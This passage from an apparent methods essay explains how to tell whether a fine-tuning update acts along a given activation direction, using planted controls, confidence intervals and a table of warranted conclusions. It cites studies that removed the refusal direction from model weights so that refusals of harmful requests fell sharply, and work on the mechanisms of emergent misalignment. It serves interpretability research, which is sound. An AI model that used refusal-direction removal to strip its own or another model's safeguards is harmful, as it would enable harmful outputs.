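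Sinii and colleagues found a spread-out effect of this kind in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. About 70% of the benefit from the second-to-last layer's vector remained when the vector bypassed attention in the final block. They could not recover the rest by steering any single attention head, which suggests that several heads act together. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, the value matrix of a single head accounted for the difference.

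### Making a low score informative

Low overlap is much better evidence against a narrow claim than against a broad one. For example, overlap can test the narrow claim that the change ΔW to a particular matrix writes directly along a direction d. If dᵀΔW is exactly zero, the change cannot do this for any input.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning, on data in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, brought the rate back up to 61%. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, which is convincing evidence against the obvious explanation that refusals returned because training had undone the edit. The small reversal does not show that the models had stopped using their original refusal direction,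 because other weights or larger inputs could have restored activity along it. Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction no longer controls refusal in these models, but they did not test this by steering again after fine-tuning.

**Plant an update.** A measure that cannot find an effect you put there yourself cannot show that an effect is absent. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a paper on finding patterns in DNA sequences, gives the rule in a form that carries over directly: an empty result is informative only if the same analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size. For a weight update, this could work as follows:

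1. Add d to the model's activations at increasing strengths, and find the smallest shift that changes the behaviour by an amount you care about.
2. Choose an input direction w, and add a term s·dwᵀ to the real update. Set s so that the term causes this smallest shift on real inputs.
3. Rerun the whole analysis, with the same cutoffs and number format.
4. Repeat with other choices of w, and record how often the analysis detects the planted term.

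Planting also shows why it matters to weight the update by its inputs. Suppose the smallest shift that changes behaviour is 2 units and the input along w is always about 20. The planted term then needs a strength of only s = 0.1. If the whole update has a Frobenius norm of 10, the term adds 0.1²/10², or 0.01%, to the projection energy. Chance gives 0.024% in 4,096 dimensions, so the unweighted measure would almost certainly miss the effect. If the update's average squared shift on real inputs is 100, the planted term adds 2² = 4, so about 4% of the input-weighted energy lies along d.

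The planted effect also has to work as intended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluated a test of whether removing a feature's direction harms predictions of its concept more than other predictions. As a positive control, the study removed the direction to which the concept's output score was most sensitive. The test detected this effect in 79% and 100% of cases at two layers of Pythia-160m. It detected only 7% at one layer of Pythia-410m, but the control itself had failed there, because removing the direction harmed other predictions more in 93% of cases. The study therefore relied on the control only at the two layers where this rarely happened.

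Nadaf used a planted control to rule out a different property, unusual flatness of the loss along the persona directions. One theory of emergent misalignment predicts this flatness, which would give an exponent above 2 in a fitted curve. The fitted exponents were all about 2.00. The same procedure gave 4.00 on a planted flat direction, so it could have detected flatness.

To show that a mechanism is absent, a study needs to choose the smallest effect of interest before seeing the results and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. A result that is not significantly different from zero can mean that the experiment was too small, as in the search for similar LoRAs by Pulici and colleagues. Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 4 percentage points of input-weighted energy above a matched control, and repeated runs give a difference of 0.5 points. 95% intervals of −0.5 to 1.5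 and −4 to 5 both include zero, but only the first rules out a 4-point effect.

One of Nadaf's null results failed this kind of check. The experiment tested whether removing one component from the weights would reduce misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. The estimated difference was −0.23 in standardized units, with an interval that included zero. When Nadaf recalculated the interval with prompts as the unit of analysis, it extended beyond the range set in advance as negligible. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was also outside that range. Nadaf therefore reports failing to find a difference, without claiming that there was none.

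A projection test covers only what the matrix learned to write, so it is worth removing the direction as well as the update. Removing d from the fine-tuned model's activations tests whether the behaviour depends on d at all, regardless of what put it there. However, a removal test on the finished model can understate how much training relied on a direction. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after training, misalignment fell by 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%), but when the subspace was unavailable throughout training, there was no misalignment.

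### What each pattern of results supports

In the table below, a measure is "sensitive" if it weights the update by real inputs, detects a planted update and has an interval that excludes the smallest effect of interest. "No effect" means that the interval for the change in behaviour excludes the smallest change that matters.

| Overlap with d | Remove the part of the update along d | Remove d from the fine-tuned model's activations | Warranted conclusion |
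|---|---|---|---|
| Low, measure not shown to be sensitive | Not tested | Not tested | None about the mechanism |
| Low, sensitive measure | Not tested | Not tested | This matrix has not learned to write along d enough to matter by itself. The total over all matrices still needs checking. |
| Low | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | A small part of the update is necessary, and the overlap score understated its importance. |
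| Low, sensitive measure | No effect | Behaviour disappears | The behaviour uses d, but fine-tuning engages it indirectly, for example through attention or earlier layers. |
| Low, sensitive measure | No effect | No effect | The finished model does not need d for this behaviour. It may use another direction for the same concept, or have a backup. |
| Low for every known direction and layer, sensitive measures | No effect, even when removed together | No effect, even when removed together | The known mechanism is probably absent. An unknown version of it remains possible. |
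| High | No effect | No effect | The update writes along d, but the behaviour does not depend on it. |
| High | No effect | Behaviour disappears | The behaviour uses d, but the original weights or other updates can supply enough of it. |
| High | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | The part of the update along d is necessary. Keeping only that part would test whether it is also sufficient. |

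An update can have high overlap with d without having an effect. In experiments by Song and colleagues, most of each training step lay in directions that contributed almost nothing to learning. An update can also write along d because fine-tuning on almost any text does so, or because d is close to a direction that controls something else, such as the format of the answer. A matched control can identify the first cause. To check for the second, you can measure the other behaviour while removing d.
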